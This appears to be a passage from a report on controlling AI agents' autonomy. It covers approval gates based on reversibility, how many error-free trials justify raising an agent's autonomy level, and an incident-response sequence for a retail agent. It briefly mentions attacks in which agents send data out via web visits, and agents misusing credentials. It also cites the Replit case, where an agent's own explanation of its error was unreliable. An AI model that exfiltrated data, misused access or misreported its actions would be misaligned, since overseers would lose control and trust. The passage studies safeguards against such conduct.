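Even the airline gains may not come from judging reversibility well. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, the researchers allowed only actions with an exact reversal. The airline's tools offered no exact reversals, so this gate blocked almost every change, yet the reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may do better when it can change very little. Reward also doesn't measure harm, so the experiment can't show how many damaging errors the gate prevented.

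Waghmare and Sufi estimated the number of approval requests by replaying recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 harmless runs, their reversibility gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times. A rule that asked before every change and never before reading would have asked 1,895 times. Reversibility classes therefore didn't reduce the number of requests, which was about 1.6 per run under either rule.

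The gate did better against attacks. It would have stopped all 29 attacks in which the researchers could identify the harmful action, compared with 18 for the plain rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating a web visit as a possible way to send data out, and when the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate would have stopped only 18. Another rule, which asked only before severe actions, needed just 1,087 approvals in the harmless runs but would have stopped only nine of the 29 attacks.

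The replay shows when each rule would have required the agent to ask a person, but not whether the person would have answered correctly. The agent in the replay also had no approved budget for compensable actions. The retailer's refund limits provide one, which is largely why its employees would face so few requests.

### When to raise a level

An agent that has made no errors in 300 trials may still make about 100 errors in its next 10,000 actions. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would get through 300 trials without an error about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean trials rule out only rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

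| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors this would mean in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6.6% | 660 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,600 | 0.08% | 8 |

An agent needs far more trials when its errors are harder to reverse. With good backups, the wholesaler could stop requiring approval if its agent erred in fewer than one deletion in 15, and it would need about 44 error-free trials to show this. With no backups, the threshold would be one in 1,200, which would take about 3,600 error-free trials, or about 5,700 if the agent made one error along the way.

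The retailer can use approvals as these trials at no extra cost, because every request that an employee refuses or corrects counts as an error. But if the employee catches only 60 per cent of errors, the retailer needs 500 requests with no errors found to learn as much as it would from 300 with perfect checking.

For some actions, the agent can't realistically earn a higher level this way. Approving the mass email costs £15, which is worthwhile unless fewer than about one mailing in 480 would be wrong. Showing that the error rate is this low would take more than 1,400 checked mailings without an error, or 27 years at one a week. For £2,000 refunds, the retailer would need about 3,300 requests without an error, which would take three years at three a day.

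Smaller steps are more practical. Before raising the refund limit from £100 to £200, the retailer would need about 600 clean requests for refunds of up to £200. It should raise the limit on total daily refunds separately, since that limit protects it from a run of errors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and evaluating the agent continuously to decide when to expand or reduce them.

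The trials count only if somebody checked the results and the requests resemble those the agent will face afterwards. Testing the agent on 300 polite requests from employees shows little about how it will handle customers who try to get refunds dishonestly. Errors can also cluster, so 300 requests in one quiet week are weaker evidence than 300 spread over three months. If the supplier changes the model, the old record no longer applies directly, and the retailer should return to the earlier limit until it has tested the new model.

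Before raising an action's level of autonomy, the retailer should have both a clean record and a current pass in the recovery drill, because recovery can deteriorate while the record stays clean. It should change one action at a time. If it raises several levels in the same week and complaints increase, it will struggle to tell which change caused the increase.

### Lowering a level after an incident

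The retailer should decide in advance which errors will lower an action's level of autonomy. For £50 refunds, approval becomes worthwhile if more than about one in 30 is wrong, which is three or four a week at 15 refunds a day. For harm that can't be priced, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger, a single error should be enough to lower the level.

Software should make the first reduction in autonomy automatically where it can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. For instance, if refunds reach £1,000 by ten in the morning, the software can disable the refund function and alert an employee while the agent keeps answering questions about parcels. A false alarm delays some refunds by a few hours, which the retailer can accept.

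After a real incident, the team should follow a fixed order:

1. **Stop the action.** This includes queued messages, scheduled jobs and any other agents working on the same task. If only one function is at fault, the rest of the service can continue.
2. **Withdraw access.** The team disables the agent's account and replaces every password, key and token it could read, since the agent or an intruder may have used a credential meant for something else.
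3. **Preserve evidence.** Before restoring anything, someone copies the logs, the agent's instructions, its tool calls, the model version and the current state of the data. The copy has to sit where the agent can't write, and the team should also extend the life of any backup that is about to expire.
4. **Lower the level.** The agent returns to approval for the action that went wrong, and for every other action with the same cause.
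5. **Retest.** The team reproduces the error in a copy of the system, confirms that the repair prevents it, and repeats the recovery drill.

Speed matters most in the first two steps. Preserving evidence can slow the recovery, so if a website loses £8,000 in sales every hour, the team may reasonably make only a quick copy of the logs and damaged data before restoring the service. It shouldn't skip the copy, because without it nobody may be able to tell which customers the error affected. The Replit case showed that the agent's own explanation isn't a substitute.

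Deciding which actions share a cause takes judgment. If the agent refunded the wrong customers because the software matched chats to the wrong accounts, its address changes and emails are equally unreliable, and all of them should need approval. If it misread the refund policy, only refunds are affected. A broad reduction in autonomy, such as Amazon's reported 90-day "code safety reset", is sensible while the cause is uncertain, but approvers may become less careful if it lasts for months.

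One success after a repair shouldn't restore the agent's old level of autonomy. Its earlier clean trials took place before anyone knew about the fault, so the count for the affected actions starts again from zero. The retailer's agent would need to handle another 600 clean refund requests before its limit returns to £200. Until then, it can still prepare each refund for an employee to approve.
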